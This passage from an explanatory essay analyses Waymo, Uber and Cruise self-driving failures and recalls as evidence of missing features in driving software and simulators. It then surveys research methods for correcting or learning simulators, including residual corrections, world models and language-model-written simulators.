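The third recall concerns a rare arrangement of vehicles. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion.

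The second collision makes a systematic error likely, because a sensor glitch or unlucky timing would probably not have affected two cars in the same way within minutes. Most vehicles travel roughly where their wheels point, and most trailers follow the vehicle in front, but the pickup did neither. A predictor without a variable for "towed at an angle" would get the pickup's path wrong however well it was tuned, unless it relied on the pickup's recent motion instead. The towing arrangement would then be a missing feature, and recent motion would be a good substitute for it. But a predictor with the right variables and too few examples of towing could make the same error, and Waymo did not publish what it changed.

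### School buses and flood water

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for such buses. By mid-November the company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, but no collisions.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) points to a change in how Waymo's software predicted what other road users were about to do, rather than a failure to recognize school buses. The software recognized them as "priority vehicles" and included features to keep Waymo's cars out of their way. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to stop blocking it.

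The timing is strong evidence against a missing category. The rule about priority vehicles existed before the problem, and the early departures began only with the new predictions. According to Waymo, the software had the category and the requirement to stop, but a mistaken prediction triggered a competing rule. Waymo installed an update between 5 and 17 November 2025 that stopped this rule from overriding the requirement to wait.

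The violations continued. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the update had been adequate, noting that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. The period after the repair was about a year and the period before it only about two months, so a repair could substantially reduce the rate and still have most of the incidents come after it. But a repair that had fully removed the cause would have left few incidents, if any. Either the competing rule still took precedence in some situations, or the cars were passing buses for a second reason that Waymo had missed in its first diagnosis.

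In the flooding case too, the car recognized the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. Unlike the wheeled robot in the wet corridor, the car responded to the sight of water, but not strongly enough.

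The fault may have been a badly set threshold, if the software required more certainty before stopping on a fast road because stopping there is itself dangerous. The software may instead have lacked a feature, an estimate of the water's depth, and so produced the same warning and response for deep and shallow floods. Waymo's interim remedy helps in either case because it keeps the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. When Waymo filed the recall in May 2026, it was still developing a final remedy.

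### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the defect may have occurred because the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

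Failing to recognize a construction zone is a perception error, while putting another hazard first is a priority error. The June update addressed both by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also began to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more scope to help. The phrase "improve the recognition" suggests that the construction-zone category existed before the update.

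These changes were not enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It also filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, but had no final remedy by the end of November.

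In the sorting test, the first kind of evidence for a missing feature was a failed repair, provided that the repair was a serious attempt at tuning. The evidence here is ambiguous. Eleven incidents in six weeks look bad after thirteen in the spring, but Waymo has not published how many construction zones its cars passed correctly in either period. The June update also did more than tune numbers, and the autumn incidents may have had different causes. The most specific explanation that Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quotes from the company is "unusual circumstances".

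A closed lane is easy to leave out of a simulator because it may have no physical effect on a car that enters it. The gap between two cones is wide enough for a car, and the road behind them may be smooth. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. As with the vase in the cleaning robot's path, fitting a simulator to recordings of these drives would not reveal that anything was missing.

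### Police in control of traffic

The closest real case to the hypothetical ambulance also occurred on a California freeway in November 2026. A Waymo car caught behind a police rolling roadblock tried to overtake it. In such a roadblock, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. Rivers adds that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

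Hogan had also been confused on first encountering a rolling roadblock, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, assuming that an officer swerving with flashing lights did not want to be passed. A driver can infer the right action from general knowledge without having practised it, but the Waymo car evidently did not make that inference.

The car could probably tell a patrol car from ordinary traffic. Waymo's June update had included an improved response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, so the software almost certainly had a category for them. But it may not have represented the difference between a patrol car that is merely driving with its lights on, which other cars may sometimes need to pass, and one that is holding back the traffic behind it. The two can look identical for a second or two, and only the weaving over a longer period distinguishes them. If the software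 did not represent that difference, better recognition of police lights would not have helped.

The car may instead have identified the roadblock but prioritized getting away from an erratic vehicle, much as cars had prioritized other hazards in the construction zones. Neither Hogan nor Rivers reports an official finding about the cause.

Waymo's second recall in November 2026 concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

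Most likely, the car stopped as directed, lost sight of the officer and set off again. If so, its state was missing the officer's standing instruction. A junction with an officer hidden behind a truck looks the same at that moment as a junction with no officer, but a car has to wait at the first and may go at the second. It can tell them apart only by remembering what it saw earlier. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's office robot had the same problem with its two identical halls, and the Uber car similarly lost its history when an object's class changed.

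A simulator could easily include officers who give signals but no trucks that block the car's view of an officer. A simulated car would then gain nothing by remembering the signal. Engineers could fix this by adding more obstructions, which most driving simulators can presumably already represent. Whether the lack of obstructions counts as a missing feature depends on the simulator, and Waymo has not described this part of its simulator.

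### Driving policies trained entirely in simulation

For some driving systems, researchers have published what the simulator contained, so failures can be traced to training with much more confidence. In an early example, *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Matthias Müller, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a driving policy in a simulator and then ran it on a real one-fifth-scale truck without further training.

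Their method shielded the policy from most of the differences between the simulator and the world. One network labeled every pixel of each camera image as road or not road. The policy received only these labels and chose points for the truck to head towards, and a conventional controller turned those points into steering and throttle commands. Changes in texture, lighting or motor response therefore had little effect on the policy. The truck drove in a variety of conditions on two continents.

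That result supports deliberate omission, and it fits Walsh and colleagues' condition for merging states, because a small truck that only has to follow roads and take turnings rarely needs more information. The same map would be useless for giving way, because it labels an ambulance, a van and a hedge all as "not road". No amount of extra training on such maps could separate them, even though the camera had recorded the difference.

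In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple worked on a far larger scale, training a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without recordings of human drivers. Copies of the policy controlled the surrounding traffic, an approach called self-play. They varied the simulated road users and the weights in their rewards, so some drove aggressively and others cautiously. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, and in the team's own simulator it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

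The team also examined the policy's remaining failures. On Waymax, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the policy collided in 187 of about 44,000 scenarios. In just over half of the collisions, a vehicle controlled by the benchmark made a move the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into its car. In about 42%, the scenario began with the car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The team judged only five collisions avoidable. On nuPlan, another benchmark based on recordings, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car because they could not react to it. In the other two, another road user ran a red light.

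The pedestrians' ability to react is also a missing feature, but it is missing from the test rather than from training. We can therefore learn a lot from the analysis about the benchmarks, but rather little about what the policy would get wrong on a street.

The strong results are evidence that varied traffic can teach a policy to handle human drivers it never encountered in training, which many people would have expected to require human data. They are much weaker evidence about features the simulator leaves out, because the benchmarks leave out many of the same features. A policy that receives other vehicles as boxes with a position, size and speed gets the same input from an ambulance as from a van of equal size, so it would treat them the same way. A benchmark that scores collisions and progress would not penalize this, and the failure could appear only if someone checked whether the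 car gave way.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below apply to the driving software, since the records support no firm verdict on a simulator.

| Failure | What the record shows | Repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | No goal for people crossing away from crosswalks, and history discarded | History kept, harder braking allowed | Distinction missing |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Impact taken for a side collision | Car stays still | Misjudged, perhaps with a missing distinction |
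| Two Waymo cars hit a towed pickup, 2023 | Motion probably mispredicted | Unspecified software change | Undetermined, possibly a missing distinction |
| Waymo car hits a pole, 2024 | Low damage score and no hard edge on the map | Software and map corrected | Wrong value |
| Waymo cars hit gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Fault in detection or in response | Several software updates | Undetermined |
| Waymo cars pass school buses, 2025 | A competing rule overrode the duty to wait | Priority changed, but violations continued | Misjudged, with a wrong priority |
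| Waymo car enters flood water, 2026 | Water detected, but the car only slowed | Restrictions on where and when cars drive | Wrong response, reason unknown |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Zone not recognized, or another hazard put first | Software update, then withdrawal from freeways | Misjudged, or a wrong priority |
| Waymo car tries to pass a rolling roadblock, 2026 | No published finding | Withdrawal from freeways | Undetermined, possibly a missing distinction |
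| Waymo car loses sight of an officer, 2026 | Officer briefly hidden before a collision | Software update | Probably missing memory |

None of the ten cases meets the sorting test for a feature missing from a simulator, because nobody outside the companies knows what settings their simulators allow. The Uber crash is the only case in which official investigators identified a distinction that the software failed to make. The software probably failed in the same way in the hidden officer case, and it may have done so in the roadblock and towed pickup cases.

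In at least five of the ten failures, the software already had a category for the thing it mishandled: the pole, the school bus, the flood, the construction zone and the collision itself. A strange accident therefore doesn't always mean that a category was missing, as it was for the ambulance. The count may also reflect which failures companies can describe. Engineers can report a low damage score or a wrong priority because the software has a variable for it, but a distinction nobody thought of may appear in a filing only as "unusual circumstances".

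The table leaves out a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Claims Journal reported in November that NHTSA and the NTSB had both opened investigations. The NTSB's investigation may be more useful for sorting the crash by cause, because the NTSB learned of the discarded histories in Tempe from Uber's internal data, not from a recall form.

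## Ways to add the missing feature

To make the robot slow down on wet floors, its engineers have to notice that the simulator is missing something, work out that it is water, and add water to the training. A method that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others.

### Noticing, naming and representing

The missing feature is fairly easy to notice in the corridor, because the robot overshoots its line and the errors left after fitting cluster at the wet patch. It is harder to notice when a car drives past an ambulance, because the car's recorded speed and position look normal. People will notice the problem only if someone complains or an engineer watches the video with the traffic rules in mind.

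Naming the missing feature means finding the variable that explains the errors. If the errors coincide with bright patches of floor in the camera images, the shine is a usable cue even before anyone has established that the liquid on the floor is water.

Representing the feature can require changes in up to three places:

| Missing feature | Simulated world | Agent's observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
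| Wet patch | Slippery patches that shine | Camera image of the floor ahead | No change, because overshooting already costs points |
| Vase | A vase that breaks when the robot hits it | The vase's position, or an image of it | A penalty for breaking it |
| Ambulance | Emergency vehicles with lights and sirens | The lights or the siren | A penalty for blocking the way |

The wet patches must start partway along the corridor, and the robot must see them in time to brake. If the last 5 m before the line are wet, the robot has to start braking 1.3 m before the water, so the simulated camera must show the water's shine from at least that far away.

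Once engineers have added the wet patches and their shine to the simulator, the two standard remedies become useful again. Randomization can vary the position, length and friction of the patches, and system identification can estimate the wet friction from recorded slides. Training now favours a policy that reacts to the shine, because it scores higher than one that ignores it.

All of that requires someone to have thought of water. Several newer methods try to avoid having to name the missing feature by learning the simulator's errors from real data.

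### Learning a correction from paired steps

The usual way to learn a correction has four stages. Deng and colleagues used it for ASTRA, and they credit Golemo and co-authors with the pairing of real and simulated steps.

1. Record a real transition: the state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. Reset the simulator to the state that matches s.
3. Apply the same action a in the simulator and note its prediction, f_sim(s, a).
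4. Train a model g to predict the difference, s′ − f_sim(s, a), from the information available before the step.

The corrected simulator then predicts f_sim(s, a) + g, and a policy trains in it as usual. The actuator network and the corrections for athletic humanoids and colliding blocks are variations on this idea, although some correct the torque or the command instead of the next state.

Suppose the simulator's friction is 0.6 and the robot in the corridor brakes fully for a tenth of a second from 5 m/s. The simulator predicts a new speed of 4.41 m/s. That is right on the dry floor, but the real speed on the wet patch is 4.90 m/s. The difference to learn is therefore 0 on the dry floor and 0.49 m/s on the wet patch.

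If g receives only the speed and the brake command, its inputs are identical in the two cases. With a tenth of the recordings from the wet patch, its best prediction is the average, 0.05, which is no better than setting the friction to 0.55.

The robot's history can distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. If the robot was already braking on the water during the previous step, it slowed by only 0.1 m/s in that step, instead of the 0.6 m/s it would have lost on a dry floor. A network with memory can learn that one weak response to the brakes will be followed by another, and predict a difference close to 0.49.

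But the history contains no sign of the water before the first braking step on the patch. The brightness of the floor would reveal the water earlier if the engineers make it an input to g and the simulator can draw a shiny patch on a matt floor.

A correction can still help in conditions somewhat outside those in its data. Deng and colleagues lengthened a simulated four-legged robot's leg segments by a quarter. A policy trained on the original robot with the correction still got through a simple maze in 65% of trials, compared with 21% for a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator.

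### Corrections for camera images

Subtracting one camera image from another rarely gives a useful correction, because a tiny shift of the camera changes thousands of pixels. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead applied the correction to a compressed description of the scene.

Their program first learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, from simulated experience. An encoder compresses each image, together with the robot's speed, into a short code z. A second network takes the present code and action and produces a list of scores, u, for the possible values of the next code. The program then freezes both networks and trains a small extra network, δ, on real recordings. The corrected probabilities for the next code are

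softmax(u + δ(z, a)),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. A policy trains inside the corrected model and then runs on the robot.

The team tested the method on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that follows a lane by camera. They used about two million simulated steps, then 10,000 real ones, or about 17 minutes of driving by a person. The uncorrected policy drove round the track but strayed far from the lane's centre, and the correction kept it close. In a harder test, the team reversed the effect of every command on the real robot, and only the corrected policy completed any laps.

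Reversed commands are a large but regular error, since the same code and action always need the same correction. Lanier and colleagues assume that the agent's observation contains everything needed to predict the next step, and that the simulator and the world share the same states and rewards. They leave hidden variables to future work, and suspect that small data sets are enough only for conceptually simple changes.

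The frozen encoder might also discard the shine that marks a wet floor. During training, the program randomly altered the lighting and colours of the images and trained the network to reconstruct the originals, so that the code would omit such details. That helps a robot cope with a different laboratory, but it could also lead the encoder to omit a puddle's shine as irrelevant lighting, and no later correction based on z could then recover it. The method also reuses the reward learned in simulation. This is convenient when nobody can score the real runs, but it does not add any penalty that the reward lacks.

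### When the past gives no warning

In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) dispute the assumption that a robot's history reveals what its sensors do not. For example, a walking robot without a camera can step on the edge of a block when nothing in its earlier movements indicated that the block was there. A model that predicts the next moment from the past can then only average over the possible outcomes.

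Their method instead uses the outcome of each step. One network takes a completed step (the observation, the action and the next observation) and compresses whatever part of the next observation the first two do not explain into a code. If a foot hit an edge, the code captures the sudden jolt. Another network translates codes from simulated steps into the codes that similar events would produce in reality. During policy training, the program runs a simulator step, translates its code, works out the corresponding real outcome and overwrites the simulator's state with it.

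The real and simulated recordings don't have to match step by step, which is useful because nobody can make a real foot hit the same edge the same way twice. To keep the translation faithful without matched pairs, the program also translates each code back and penalizes any difference from the original.

Yao and colleagues compared prediction errors between simulators with different physical parameters, one of which stood in for the real world. For a Go2 carrying a loose 5 kg ball in a box, the new method's error was 0.148, against 0.298 for a recurrent model that relied on history. For a robot arm under random forces, the errors were 0.401 and 0.515. The new method had an advantage because it could use the outcome of the step in the first simulator, where the hidden force was already acting, while the recurrent model had to forecast it. This advantage is reasonable for a method meant to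 improve a training simulator, but a robot in the field would not have that outcome available.

History also had some value. In the arm test, the current observation and action alone accounted for about 70% of the variation in the hidden force, and adding the outcome raised this to about 75%.

The team then tested the Go2 with its loose ball in the real world, using 20 minutes of recordings. The average error in following turning commands was 0.18 radians per second with the new method, 0.25 without any adaptation and 0.33 with domain randomization. The robot used a quarter less power with domain randomization than with the new method, probably because it moved too cautiously. Each result is a single figure, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

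The method needs a simulator that contains the loose ball, or at least something that produces similar jolts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover physics that the simulator leaves out altogether, such as a payload that exists only in reality. In the corridor, the method could make a simulated wet patch behave more like a real one, but someone would have to add the patch to the simulator first.

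### Simulators learned from driving and video

A different approach is to learn the whole simulator from recordings. If puddles, ambulances and police roadblocks appear in enough video, a network trained to predict the next frames may learn to reproduce them even if nobody listed them as features.

The best-known example is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser). Engineers can change the simulated car's driving, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

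Such a model can go beyond the company's own recordings. NVIDIA makes a similar point about OmniDreams, its generative driving simulator. A simulator reconstructed from one recorded drive is reliable only near the recorded route, but OmniDreams can show the view after a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight.

A simulator can also include traffic that reacts to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed recordings to walking into a video in which nobody responds to you. The pedestrians who walked into the self-play car on the nuPlan benchmark had the same limitation. Waymo uses simulation for training as well as testing, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), so what the simulator contains can affect how the cars drive.

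An engineer who asks for heavy rain may get puddles, spray and slower traffic without having thought of any of them. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that someone must add each missing feature by hand.

### Do learned simulators keep the rare distinctions?

A network trained to predict video may not learn rare events, because it minimizes its average error and rare events contribute very little to that average. If rolling roadblocks occur in one freeway recording in 100,000, any improvement in predicting those recordings is divided by 100,000 in the average. A small improvement in predicting the texture of tarmac could reduce the average error more. A network with spare capacity may learn both, but the objective gives the roadblock no extra weight for being more important.

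The published evidence does not settle the question. Waymo's announcement offers only demonstrations, with no measurements of how closely the rare scenes match real ones. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in early studies of GAIA-3, the British company Wayve's world model, simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results, and five times fewer synthetic tests had to be rejected. A simulator can agree well with real results over many ordinary tests and still make large errors in a few unusual ones. Wayve and the University of Warwick have a government-funded project to validate such models.

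A more informative test would use pairs of scenes that differ in one decisive detail, such as whether a patrol car with its lights on drives straight or weaves across the lanes. Researchers could check whether the simulated traffic, like real drivers, passes the car that drives straight and stays behind the one that weaves. They could also repeat the test after removing all recordings of roadblocks from the training data, to see how much the model learned from general video.

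A scene can also look right but have the wrong physical effects. *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), on GAIA-3's predecessor, lists the car's motion among the inputs that steer the generated video, along with other road users, the weather and the type of road. The video model therefore does not compute whether the tyres grip. Another program has to make the car slide when the road is wet, and engineers have to connect that program to the video model. Otherwise, the result could resemble the simulator with random gloss, where floors shine but grip as usual.

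Waymo's record in 2026 shows that being able to generate a hazard is not enough to make a car handle it safely. Two months after the company published its simulated flooded street, one of its cars detected flood water on a real road, slowed down and drove in. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car's software had trained on such scenes, or whether the simulated water was deep enough to matter. DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, argues in a column titled *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* ("Why do world models for self-driving get stuck at roadworks?") that such recalls can't simply be blamed on world models, because a car may still fail in a scene its training covered when speed, traffic and temporary signs combine in a new way. This is a fair defence of the simulators, but it also means that a list of the hazards they can depict is weak evidence of safety.

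### Who specifies the reward?

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models* that reinforcement learning researchers often define a world model narrowly as two learned functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The broader use of the term covers video generators that have no reward. A video generator may show a car driving past an ambulance in perfect detail without indicating that this is bad.

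Waymo uses a second AI system, the Critic, to look for undesirable driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo writes that it is "tuned to catch a range of driving behaviors", from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. People therefore still decide what counts as bad driving, though they may not write a formula for each case. If the Critic does not flag overtaking a rolling roadblock, even a perfect simulation of one will not teach the car to stay behind it.

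Recorded human driving could fill part of this gap. Drivers pull over for ambulances, and a policy trained to imitate them can learn to do the same without an explicit penalty. Unlike the motion data from the two homes with different vases, these recordings contain information about value. But imitation needs enough examples, and it also copies bad habits.

Waymo also uses vision-language models, which combine images with general knowledge from text, for scenes such as an officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Hogan worked out what to do behind a weaving patrol car in a similar way, without having practised it. The models add the missing distinction to the car's software instead of its simulator. They can't replace memory, though, and the collision that led to the hand-signal recall in November 2026 happened after something hid the officer from view.

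### Training on simulated and real data together

A simpler option is to train directly on both simulated and real data. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) describe how Bu and co-authors generated labelled pictures of fire hydrants and crosswalks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added them to a small set of real street images. The mixture improved object detection on real-world benchmarks. In this case simulation filled a gap in the real data, but a feature missing from the simulation has to come from real data, which is harder because real data are scarce.

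The proportion of simulated to real runs matters a great deal. Suppose one simulated corridor in ten is slippery, and half are glossy regardless of friction. In reality, one braking run in ten is on a wet floor, and only the wet floors shine. With 10,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones, 5,010 runs are on glossy floors, and 510 of those floors are slippery. That is 10.2%, hardly more than the 10% for simulated floors in general, so shine looks useless as a cue.

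If the training program gives the real runs the same total weight as the simulated ones, a glossy floor in the weighted data is slippery 25% of the time and a matt one less than 4%. Shine is then a cue worth using, though it remains much weaker than in the real corridor. A network that can tell real images from simulated ones might do better by using shine only in the real ones. But 100 real runs include only ten on wet floors, which are very few examples for learning anything from images.

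In robotics, a common form of mixing is to train in simulation first and continue on real data. Lanier and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks, after changing the physics with wind, extra torque or reversed commands. They used 4.5 million decisions from the original version of each task and 40,000 from the changed one. Continuing to train the whole model sometimes helped at first, but every version eventually overfitted the small data set and got worse. The small correction network kept its performance through three million updates, though it too could overfit with only 10,000 decisions from the changed task.

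Direct training on the target data did better when the simulator left out a lot. When Deng and colleagues used their crudest humanoid model, further training on data from the full model gave results close to those from training on that data alone. With more detailed simulators, further training added little. In a maze task, they also varied the number of recordings used for the correction. Most of the improvement came between 50 and 150 recordings, and going from 150 to 300 raised the success rate by less than 10%.

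Those recordings covered conditions that the robot met all the time. More recordings of a dry corridor would not help the braking robot.

### Letting a language model propose the structure

Language models can help with naming, because they have read about far more causes of failure than any one engineering team has encountered. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, built this into a loop:

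1. A language model reads a description of the system and writes simulator code, including which parts exist and which affect which.
2. A fitting program chooses the numbers in the code to match recorded data.
3. The program tests the result on other data and describes the remaining errors in words, for example that the simulator predicts too many intensive-care patients at weekends.
4. The language model revises the code, and the loop repeats.

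The team tested it on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital with a limited number of beds. All three "real" systems were hand-written simulators, and none involved a robot. The table gives the distance between predicted and true outcomes, where lower is better.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer network trained on data alone | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
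| Language model's first code, no fitting | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First code, fitted by evolutionary search | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| Revised code, fitted by evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| Revised code, fitted by Bayesian inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

Code from the language model was usually a much better starting point than a network with no structure. It is less clear whether revising that code helped. With the same fitting method, revision barely changed the results for the epidemic and the hospital, and the supply-chain results varied too much between runs to tell whether it helped. The large improvement for the hospital came with a different fitting method, so much of it may be due to ordinary calibration.

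The language model also received a written description of each system. The tests therefore show that it can turn a description into a working simulator, which is easier than suggesting a cause that nobody has mentioned. A fair test for the corridor would give the model the logs, some camera images and the pattern of errors, and check whether it proposes water.

Fitting the simulator also doesn't show that its proposed structure is correct. Holt and colleagues warn that the Bayesian uncertainty is valid only if the code has the right structure, so a simulator without wet patches can give a narrow but misleading range for friction. The researchers also still wrote the objective by hand, setting the cost of each extra bed at 10 and each day of lockdown at 20 when they used the hospital simulator to choose a policy.

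### Is this only system identification with more parameters?

A sceptic could say that all these methods are system identification on a larger scale. A correction network has weights that are fitted to real data, and even a simulator's structure can be written as a parameter. Holt and colleagues, for example, divide the parameters into a structural part λ, which specifies what exists and what affects what, and a numerical part ω.

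A correction with fixed inputs can repair a wrong equation, but it can repair a missing feature only if something in its inputs is related to that feature. Lanier and colleagues' network δ may have many thousands of weights, but it receives only z and a. If those are the same for a wet and a dry floor, δ gives the same correction for both, whatever its weights.

Adding an input or a state variable makes available models that no fit of the old family could produce. Lanier and colleagues write that calibration can fall short if the allowed parameter values include no good approximation of reality, and that the simulator's transition function may then need to change. With the floor's brightness as an input, the best approximation is no longer a friction of 0.55 everywhere, and more recordings of slides are worth collecting.

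If an engineer started with a family containing every simulator a language model could write, as the sceptic could suggest, choosing a member would be system identification by definition. The family would probably contain a close match for the real corridor, but recordings alone would seldom be enough to identify it.

Suppose the puddle stays in the same place for a week. One enlarged simulator makes friction depend on the position along the corridor, and another makes it depend on the shine of the floor. Both reproduce the week's recordings equally well. Then the puddle moves to the last 5 m before the line. A robot trained in the first simulator brakes as if the floor there were dry, 2.1 m before the line, and crosses it at 4.6 m/s. A robot trained in the second brakes when it detects the shine and stops at the line. Anyone who knows that puddles move would choose the second simulator,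 even though the week's recordings give no reason to prefer it.
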